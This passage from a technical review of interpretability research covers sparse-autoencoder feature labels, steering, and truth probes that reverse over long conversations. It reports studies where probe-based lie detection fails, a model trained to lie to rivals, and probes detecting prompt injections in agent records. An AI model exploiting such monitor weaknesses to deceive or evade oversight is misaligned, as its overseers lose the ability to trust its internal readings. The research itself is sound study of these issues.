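If a feature stands for a concept, editing a text to express that concept in unusual words should activate the feature, but adding a few associated words to a text where the concept is absent should not. A clear failure on either test is evidence against the feature's label. Even a long list of passages that activate the feature may not show that the label is right, because the feature may be responding to words that usually accompany the concept.

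The first prediction doesn't apply to every concept. Inserting "coffee" into a text about zebras creates a mention of coffee, so a feature labelled "mentions of coffee" should fire. But inserting "therefore" doesn't turn a text into an argument, so a feature for reasoning should stay inactive.

When a prediction fails, the cause may lie in the model, the SAE or the label. The model may not represent the concept as a single direction. The SAE may miss a direction the model has, as in absorption. Or the feature may respond consistently to something its label doesn't describe, like the "coffee" feature that fired on "coffin". A probe on the same activations, or a second SAE for the same model, can help distinguish the first two causes, and testing a corrected label can reveal whether the original label was the problem.

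### Candidate reasoning features

Several studies had found "reasoning features" by comparing a model's activations on worked solutions with its activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features deserve the name. For each SAE feature, they recorded the highest activation in each of 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, all at most 64 tokens long. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

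$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s} .$$

The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ in the main runs was between 0.68 and 1.04. For bell-shaped distributions, a $d$ of 1 means that a random reasoning passage activates the feature more than a random non-reasoning passage 76 per cent of the time.

The study covers 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair two collections of reasoning text (hard mathematics problems and general questions) with seven model layers: three from Gemma 3 12B, three from Gemma 3 4B, and one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Six more use older models, and the other two rank the features differently.

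The candidate reasoning features depended heavily on which collection was used to find them. In the Gemma 3 models, the 100-feature lists from mathematics and from general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. Chance alone would produce fewer than one shared feature, but a feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

### Adding a few words

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning passages. They inserted three of these tokens into web text, at the start, at scattered points or in place of other words. They also inserted pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens with the words that usually precede them. They measured the rise in activation with Cohen's $d$ and kept the largest rise for each candidate.

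In the main configurations, 45 to 90 per cent of candidates responded, and across all 22 configurations, 43 to 96 per cent did. However, a rise of only 0.2, which is a small effect, counted as a response. The table also shows the share of candidates with a large rise of at least 0.8. All figures are percentages and come from one layer of each model.

| Model | Mathematics: any rise | Mathematics: large rise | General: any rise | General: large rise |
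|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45 | 23 | 56 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90 | 63 | 78 | 47 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 77 | 46 | 59 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 37 | 67 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 | 8 | 43 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 56 | 2 | 43 | 1 |

Inserted words rarely had a large effect in the Gemma 2 models. Each model had its own SAE, so these results don't show whether the model or the SAE explains the difference.

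Even when a feature responds to inserted words, those words may not account for all of its activity on reasoning text. In the Gemma 3 12B layer shown in the table, inserting words into web text raised the candidates' mean activation on the mathematics comparison from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning text. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the mean, and for a typical candidate the inserted words seem to explain about a third of the gap between web text and reasoning text.

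### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues next examined up to 20 candidates from each configuration that had not responded to inserted words. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the passages and tokens that most strongly activated each feature and asked it to guess what the feature detected. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages in a different style. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original passages. A paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

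One feature in Gemma 3 4B was highly active on passages in which a writer plans an explanation, for instance of how software captions images, and on travel advice that began "To reach the ancient temple ruins, tourists first need to". It did not respond to a paraphrased planning passage that began "Initial thoughts focused on why AI finds humor difficult". Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects a grammatical pattern that combines a purpose ("To reach..."), a sequence word such as "first", and a verb of obligation such as "need". If so, the feature responds consistently to that pattern, and only its label, "reasoning", is wrong.

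None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations, or the 126 tested in the others, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, though, because Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes with each. A feature that missed one paraphrase in ten at random would miss at least three out of 50 in 89 per cent of cases. Many useful features are about that unreliable, judging by the sensitivity scores that Tian and colleagues measured. Gemini also made the final judgement on each feature, and the study did not test the same procedure on features with an uncontroversial meaning.

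How early the features failed is stronger evidence than how many failed. Of the 153 features for which the study reports this timing, 31 per cent failed in the first round, when Gemini had written only five texts of each kind. To fail that early, a feature must have stayed almost inactive on at least three of the five paraphrases. A feature that misses one paraphrase in ten would miss three or more out of five less than 1 per cent of the time, so for many candidates the misses were not rare accidents.

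These results concern single features, but a model could represent reasoning across many features at once, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, He and colleagues found that small groups of features identified word senses well.

Steering the three top candidates in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent, although the paper describes the changes as minimal. The first two scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Steering at twice a feature's maximum activation probably disrupted the model's output generally, so the drop is weak evidence about whether these features represent reasoning.

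### Why an SAE might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose that every reasoning passage contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and that everything else about the reasoning varies from passage to passage. They write the activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g ,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. They give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles. If $x_i$ is the activation's component along direction $i$, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ then leads to the feature activations

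$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right) .$$

The penalty therefore shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes those smaller than $\lambda/2$. The cue is one large component, so it survives. The rest of the activation consists of many small components, most of which the penalty removes.

For example, let $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $k - 1 = 100$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64 per cent of its squared length. The other components have a typical size of only 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, and together they keep about 1 per cent. In general, the expected squared length that survives outside the cue is at most

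$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} ,$$

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep only the strongest few features.

In this account, the SAE loses the varied part, which the model's activation still contains in full. But the argument assumes that the varied part has no preferred direction. If all reasoning passages shared a second fixed direction that stood for reasoning itself, the SAE would retain it as easily as it retains "wait". The theorem explains how an SAE could lose reasoning that a model represents diffusely, but it doesn't show that models represent reasoning that way. It also assumes a given dictionary, so it doesn't describe what an SAE learns in training.

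### Labels that describe when, not what

A label taken from a feature's strongest examples describes when the feature is active, but it may not describe what happens when someone changes the activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures the two separately. A feature's input score is high if the feature is active on the words that its direction promotes, and its output score is high if steering with the feature produces those words. Features with high output scores steered the model well, while those with high input scores steered it poorly, even when they looked relevant.

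Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) instead varied the strength and sign of the steering, and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions. In Qwen3 1.7B, they examined a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples were statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added $c$ times the feature's unit-length direction to activations with an average length of about 1,577, and asked the model questions about its nature.

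| Steering strength $c$ | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Adding the direction made disclaimers much rarer, though they should have stayed common if the label described the feature's effect. At +500, the model often adopted a contemplative style, with phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic checks for repetitive text flagged none of them.

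Suppressing a feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave much cleaner text. At a strength of −200, about 89 per cent of answers were intact. Disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 per cent of answers, and the share using a collective "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent. The label correctly predicted the drop in disclaimers but not the rise in "we". The result that contradicts a label most directly therefore comes from mostly damaged text.

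Both SAEs were trained on the base versions of these models, before chat training, so the problem may come partly from the SAEs and not only from the labels. The study doesn't estimate how common the problem is. A screen of 50 features in Qwen found no further convincing case, but edits strong enough to change the model's style had usually already degraded the text.

Steering one feature at a time can also hide its role, just as removing one attention head can. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that moderately suppressing any one of three features in Qwen did not spoil recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, some answers kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations equally and none of 360 for five other groups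 of three features. In a Llama model, though, suppressing one feature strongly enough to disturb the activations by a similar amount did about as much damage as suppressing three.

### One feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the effects on the output. If $\hat h^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation in context $c$, and $\hat h^{(c)}_{-j}$ is the same reconstruction without feature $j$, the effect is

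$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\bigl(\hat h^{(c)}_{-j}\bigr) - \phi\bigl(\hat h^{(c)}\bigr) ,$$

where $\phi$ runs the remaining layers and returns a score for every token. Using the reconstruction on both sides keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the comparison. In three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, few features had effects that pointed in one consistent direction.

A feature can have a consistent role even when its effect on the output is inconsistent, and a test that looks for a single direction would miss that role. In one task, a pattern of random words repeated, and the model had to output the word that had followed the current word earlier, much as an induction head would. A feature that supports copying should make "enlarged" more likely in one prompt and a different word more likely in the next. Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like and found that their effects were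 mostly diffuse. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had orderly effects, but these usually spanned several directions.

Some of the inconsistency is predictable. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four models. A feature's properties, such as how closely other features' directions cluster around its own, helped to predict how consistent its effect would be, though the best predictor differed between models. Choosing features by their predicted behaviour gave more consistent effects in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 70M, but in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B it only reduced side effects on other features.

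To tell whether the model or the SAE is responsible, researchers can keep the model fixed and change the SAE. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this with features that respond to a single word, which are easy to match between SAEs. On the same base model, deleting such a feature did lasting damage to the model's prediction of the word with some families of SAE. With another family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Whether the model needs a feature can therefore depend on the SAE used, even for the simplest features.

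*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which audits SAEs on toy models with known features, also points out that an SAE's decoder direction can match the true feature while its encoder never activates it when that feature is present. Li and colleagues found that very small changes to a text can alter an SAE's reading while barely moving the model's activations, which also suggests that the problem is in the SAE.

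### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Any set of example texts may leave out the cases that would expose a bad label. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid examples by comparing a feature's weights with the model's own. Let $r_i$ be the row of the encoder that detects feature $i$, and $d_i$ the direction that the decoder writes. Leaving out normalisation, the two lists of scores

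$$W_E^\top r_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\, d_i$$

show which input tokens tend to activate the feature and which output tokens it promotes. The products of $d_i$ with the next layer's query and key matrices show how the feature changes what a position attends to and how much attention it attracts.

One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen", so it is easy to label. But on average, only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B promoted a coherent group of tokens. This share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, but it suggests that many features have no simple meaning in terms of output words. Some of these may direct attention instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers had many features tied to input tokens and almost none tied to output tokens, and the late layers had the reverse. A label based only on the words a feature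 promotes would therefore miss the role of many early features.

Ablation supported these readings. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing a feature with a coherent group of output tokens changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without one. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for features with such a group and 0.02 to 0.13 for those without. Features that the weights linked to attention also affected attention much more than their comparison features did.

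However, Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most strongly, so their experiments don't show that its effect is the same on other prompts. The weights are the same for every input, but they show only the feature's direct path to the output and the next layer's attention. How later layers use a feature depends on the context, and Hoang and colleagues found that this varies widely. Reading the weights is therefore a good way to correct a feature's label, but it doesn't predict the feature's full effect on a new text well.

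### Training more robust SAEs

If an SAE learns shortcuts because certain words occur together, breaking up those combinations during training might help. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30 per cent of tokens with "..." before running the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They compared SEAs trained with and without masking on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 20, 40, 80 or 160 active features per token.

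Masking helped most with absorption in the sparsest SAEs. On a scale where 100 is best, the absorption score rose from 86.1 to 88.5 in Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma. With 80 or 160 active features, the Gemma score fell slightly. Across the paper's five measures and four levels of sparsity, masking gave the better score in 14 of 20 comparisons for Pythia and only 10 of 20 for Gemma, although the paper describes the improvements as consistent. The tables give no estimate of variation between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

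On eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data, masking improved the performance of probes trained on SAE features by 1.5 per cent in Pythia and 2.4 per cent in Gemma. Probes trained directly on the model's activations still did better, so even the improved SAEs lose some of the usable information in the activations or make it harder to use.

Other methods aim to make an SAE learn the same features in every training run. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, modify a standard SAE and report greater stability and lower reconstruction error. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), by contrast, the more stable of two common designs captured less of the variation in the activations. But a feature that reappears in every run can still have the wrong label. Neither this stability nor the masking scores measure whether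 a label still holds under the edits that Ma and colleagues used.

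## Tracking representations through long conversations

Researchers usually test features on short texts, but a conversation can run to thousands of tokens, and by the end the model may represent the same words very differently. A direction measured on single questions may therefore be unreliable by the twentieth exchange.

### Familiar words in an unfamiliar structure

An artificial task shows how far a prompt alone can change the representation of a word. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited. The prompt never mentioned a grid, so the only clue was which words followed each other. Other versions used a ring or a honeycomb.

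To follow the change, they averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most (the principal components). With enough context, the words formed a grid, with neighbours next to each other. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, consistent with their ordinary meanings, but almost opposite each other around layer 26, consistent with their positions in the ring.

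Such plots can mislead, so Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Suppose three words lie on a line in the order apple, car, bird, and that each vector is a single number. If apple is at 0, bird at 1 and car at 2, the energy is $2(4 + 1) = 10$, since the sum counts each pair twice. If the context moves car to 1 and bird to 2, it falls to $2(1 + 1) = 4$. The energy would also be low if all the words had collapsed onto one point, but the plots rule that out.

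As the prompt grew, the energy fell, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid neighbour.

Words with a strong existing meaning kept it in the model's representations. When the prompt used the days of the week in a shuffled order, the first two principal components still showed the usual circle from Monday to Sunday, and a circle in the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model followed the new order anyway. Someone who looked only at the first two components would have missed the prompt's effect on the representations.

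### Does the model use the grid?

Park and colleagues suggest that the model does the task by reorganising its representations. Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. In a random walk, any word that followed the current one earlier in the list is a neighbour, so ordinary induction heads can do the task. The previous-token heads that feed into the induction heads add information about the preceding word, also a neighbour, to each word's vector, which could produce the grid as a side effect.

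A small calculation shows why this mixing would be enough. Take a random walk around a ring of ten words whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that every pair starts at a squared distance of 2. Now add to each vector the average of its two neighbours:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac12 (e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}) .$$

The squared distance falls to 1 between neighbours, but rises to 2.5 between words two steps apart and to 3 between words further apart. The distances now show the ring, even though no learning took place. Arditi did the equivalent for the grid with 16 random vectors, and the grid appeared after one round of mixing.

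The results of removing heads from the model fit this account. The full model put about 90 per cent of its probability on valid neighbours. Without the top 32 induction heads this fell to about 40 per cent, but the grid remained. Without the top 32 previous-token heads it fell to about 30 per cent and the grid broke up. Removing 32 random heads left the probability at about 85 per cent. Arditi acknowledges that the account leaves unclear why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the list.

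The grid probably contributes to the model's predictions. When Park and colleagues shifted the last word's activation along two components to match another word's position, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the shift. In a small replication, jackransome (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) found that deleting the three dimensions that held the grid lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89 to 70 per cent, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect.

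But the model can do little else with this geometry, even though researchers can read it from the activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found the same geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably continued a walk when it was part of their own reply. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens before the answer, although the geometry was just as clear. They also struggled to learn rules such as "name the word two steps down" from examples. Most models did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rules were not the main difficulty.

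### Measuring factuality during a conversation

Random walks are unlike the text language models ordinarily process. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies natural conversations, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. It tests whether a direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation still does so later.

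They used yes/no questions for which "yes" was right about as often as "no". Without this balance, a probe could succeed by detecting agreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar problem in early layers, where truth probes mostly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum or whether the model is a large language model. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

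Lampinen and colleagues added each question to the end of the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then fitted a logistic regression on generic questions to separate right answers from wrong ones, which gives a direction and a score $\phi(q, a)$ for each question and answer. The margin score adds up the differences between the right answer $a^+$ and the wrong answer $a^-$:

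$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \bigl[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\bigr] .$$

The table gives invented scores for two questions to which the dataset's right answer is "No".

| Question | "No" before | "Yes" before | "No" after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Do you experience qualia? | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The margin is $5 + 2 = 7$ before the conversation and $4 - 3 = 1$ afterwards. It is still positive even though the second question has reversed, so it matters that Lampinen and colleagues calculated the margin separately for generic questions and questions on the topic. The margin also ignores any shift that affects both answers equally. They saw such a shift after the conversation about consciousness, where all answers moved somewhat towards "not factual", and it would have affected a monitor with a fixed threshold.

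### Opposite day

Their first test used a prompt in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two simple questions wrongly. The separation between right and wrong answers to other factual questions shrank after the announcement and reversed after the two wrong answers. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, as did the factual and ethical directions in Qwen3 14B.

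This could mean the direction never represented factuality. A chat model is normally expected to give the true answer, so a regression can separate the answers equally well by detecting truth or by detecting what the model is expected to say. On opposite day the expected answer is the false one, and the direction followed the expected answer.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, but still labelled them by what is true in the real world. A direction that tracks the expected answer gets these examples wrong, so the regression had to find a direction that worked in both settings. They used this more robust direction in the main experiments.

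### Consciousness and chakras

The main experiments replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The second is useful because its false claims are less open to dispute than a claim about machine consciousness.

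In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the topic became negative. For those questions, the false answers now scored as more factual along the direction than the true ones. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as the table shows (accuracy in per cent).

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
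|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

Layer selection and question difficulty slightly confound the contrast between generic and topical questions. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the regression worked best on held-out generic questions, including after the conversations, which favours stable results on those questions. However, the results followed the same order in every layer where they could read factuality reliably. The topical questions were also harder to begin with. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) links stable beliefs to familiarity, and basic science is presumably more familiar to a model than chakras. Asking the chakra questions after the conversation about consciousness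 would help separate the effects of topic and difficulty.

Several comparisons narrow down the cause:

- **The model's own words.** The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, and the representations changed in much the same way. Gemma did not have to produce the text for the effect to occur.
- **An argument.** In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.
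- **A correction.** They added one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user mentions an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin on chakra questions part of the way back. It also reduced the margin on generic questions, which they had not expected, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of those correctly.
- **Fiction.** A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect. A story about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious had more, but still much less than the conversations.
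- **Size.** The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker form of the effect, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little. The smallest model may simply make less use of a long context.

Contrast-consistent search, a method that finds truth directions without labels, did no better. After a conversation, it often scored below chance, even on generic questions.

A long conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, measured just before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes". With no conversation in the prompt, adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, adding it pushed Gemma towards "No". On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects before and after the conversation, so steering that worked as expected in one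 long conversation did not necessarily do so in another.

### The role-play interpretation

Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. On this view, Gemma is continuing a conversation in which one speaker believes in chakras, and it represents answers from that speaker's point of view without having come to believe in chakras itself. The debate is the best evidence for this, because the representations reversed with every message, which a lasting change of belief would not do. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a model that has just written a story for a user is still playing an assistant.

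They acknowledge several limits. Each conversation needs its own questions, so they tested only a few conversations, and only a few concepts. They measured the factuality representation after the answer, so they cannot tell whether it influences what the model says. Asking the question might also change the role the model plays. They did not identify the mechanism behind the change in representations.

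### Why did the readings reverse?

The model may still represent the truth, but along a different direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that adding context changes the angle and size of truth vectors in consistent ways that depend on the layer. But the original direction still worked on generic questions, so any movement must have been specific to the topic rather than shared by all statements. That would be hard to distinguish from a change in how the model represents those particular claims.

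Another possibility is that the direction kept its meaning and the model re-evaluated the statements. This is the simplest explanation for why the answers and the readings changed together while generic facts stayed in place. The re-evaluation need not involve belief in any deep sense. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats "Peter Pan can fly" as a fictional truth, separate from empirical ones. Similarly, a model playing a character may be representing what is true for that character.

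However, playing a character does not always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They used probes to score false claims that each persona would have accepted, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Training Llama on in-character answers raised these scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims 14 per cent of the time when challenged. Prompting also changed the models' answers much more than it changed the probe scores. By contrast, training that made Llama broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

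The personas had some effect, since false claims that a persona would accept scored higher than false claims it would reject. But they did not produce a reversal like the one in Gemma. The studies differ in their models, context length and what they measured. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the representation at the end of a complete statement, while Lampinen and colleagues measured it at a "Yes" or "No" in reply to a question, where the answer expected from the speaker may affect the representation more.

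The probe may never have measured truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either. With rivals, they are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a pair of examples correctly, where 0.5 is chance) is $a$ for the true bit, it is $1 - a$ for the required answer.

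Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on allies and rivals together could still read the truth from the model's activations on rivals, scoring 1.000. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own would suggest that the model had hidden or inverted the truth. The combined probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a stored copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit. Even so, the experiment shows that a reversed probe reading is not enough to conclude that a model has stopped representing the truth.

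Lampinen and colleagues had already guarded against the simplest form of this mistake with their opposite-day examples, which serve the same purpose as Jayabahu's rivals. But they separated truth from the expected answer in only one kind of prompt. A direction that tracks what the current speaker would sincerely claim could pass the opposite-day test, because someone playing that game does not mean what they say. The same direction could still reverse when the speaker becomes someone who believes in chakras.

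The current evidence fits both this explanation and re-evaluation within a role, and it counts most strongly against a general movement of the truth direction. To help decide between the first two, researchers could train a probe on topical questions from many conversations, labelled by real-world truth, and test it on new conversations and topics. If the probe worked, the model would still be representing the truth somewhere, and the original probe would have been measuring something else. If every such probe failed, re-evaluation would become more likely. The experiment would need far more conversations than anyone has yet tested. Until someone runs it, researchers can't rule out that a lie detector that works on single questions is tracking the speaker's point of view.

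Some probes do pass a test of this kind. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracks probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity through ten turns of conversation in eight models. The readings drifted, most between the first two turns. But when the researchers instructed the models to adopt either extreme, the probes still distinguished the two on turns 2 to 10, significantly in 31 of 32 cases. Repeating the original validity test late in a conversation is a good way to distinguish a change in what the model represents from a change in what the probe measures.

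### What SAEs assume about time

Lampinen and colleagues warn that their results also affect SAEs, because people usually assume that an SAE feature means the same thing throughout a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, find a related assumption in the training objective. Training adds up the sparsity penalty $\lambda R(z_t)$ over all tokens, where $z_t$ is the list of feature activations at token $t$. In Bayesian terms, minimising the sum amounts to assuming in advance that

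$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)} .$$

A product of this form means that the features at one token are independent of those at every other token, and that the expected number of active features is the same at every token. An SAE can still pick up context, because the activation it receives already contains some. But its training does not encourage it to represent a lasting topic with the same features from one token to the next.

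Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation, and that activations later in a text took more dimensions to describe. An SAE with a fixed budget of features may therefore use different features for very similar activations.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a new part that a standard SAE encodes. On Gemma 2 2B it reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs did, and the predictable part did better on several tests of context:

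- In stories, it was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events.
- In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, it grouped the words according to the correct reading, while SAE features followed the misleading one.
- In Park and colleagues' random-walk task, it recovered the structure clearly. Replacing it with the version for another word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words, and no SAE managed this for any.
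- In dialogues, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed smoothly over time.

The dialogue test used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, usually a single exchange, so it provides little evidence about long conversations. The method also worked less well in a late layer of Llama, where the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction.

### Features with their own timescales

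Temporal Feature Analysis decides in advance which part of the code carries context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn how long to last. If $a_t$ is a feature's activation at token $t$, the feature also has a running state $s_t$, which mixes its previous state with the new activation:

$$s_t = (1 - r)\, a_t + r\, s_{t-1} .$$

The decoder uses these states to rebuild the model's activation. Training sets the coefficient $r$ separately for each feature, at a value between 0 and 0.999. A token's trace halves at every step when $r = 0.5$, but takes about 69 tokens to halve when $r = 0.99$.

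Most features were fast. In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the persistent SAE explained about as much of the variation in activations as the best standard SAE (0.93 against 0.94 in Pythia, 0.73 for both in Gemma). It adds one parameter per feature, about 16,000 in total, while the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion at the same dictionary size. Luo and colleagues also report that the persistent SAE reconstructs activations more accurately than Temporal Feature Analysis.

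The slow features help with tracking context. When exam questions from different subjects were joined into one text, a probe on the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels. However, the slow features were harder to describe. Automatic explanations predicted their activations less well than those of fast features (0.79 against 0.89 in Gemma).

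A slow feature also adds a source of error, because its state reflects the recent past as well as the present. In a debate like the one Lampinen and colleagues scripted, a feature that takes 69 tokens to fade by half would combine information from both speakers whenever their messages were short. Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens and did not test whether a feature keeps its meaning when a conversation changes the model's role.

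Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features retain evidence of a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material such as an email or web page. They gave Gemma 2 2B records of an AI agent at work, some of which contained an injection. They trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs detected the injection best at first but then fell towards chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal. Steering along the slow features also had the largest effect on whether Gemma's output reported an injection. Gemma was only an observer, so the experiment does not show whether such features influence an agent's own actions.

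## Relying on internal features for safety

A developer can use an internal feature to monitor a model while people are using it, to audit the model for dangerous tendencies, or to steer its behaviour. A feature may be robust enough for one of these uses but not for another.

### What each use requires

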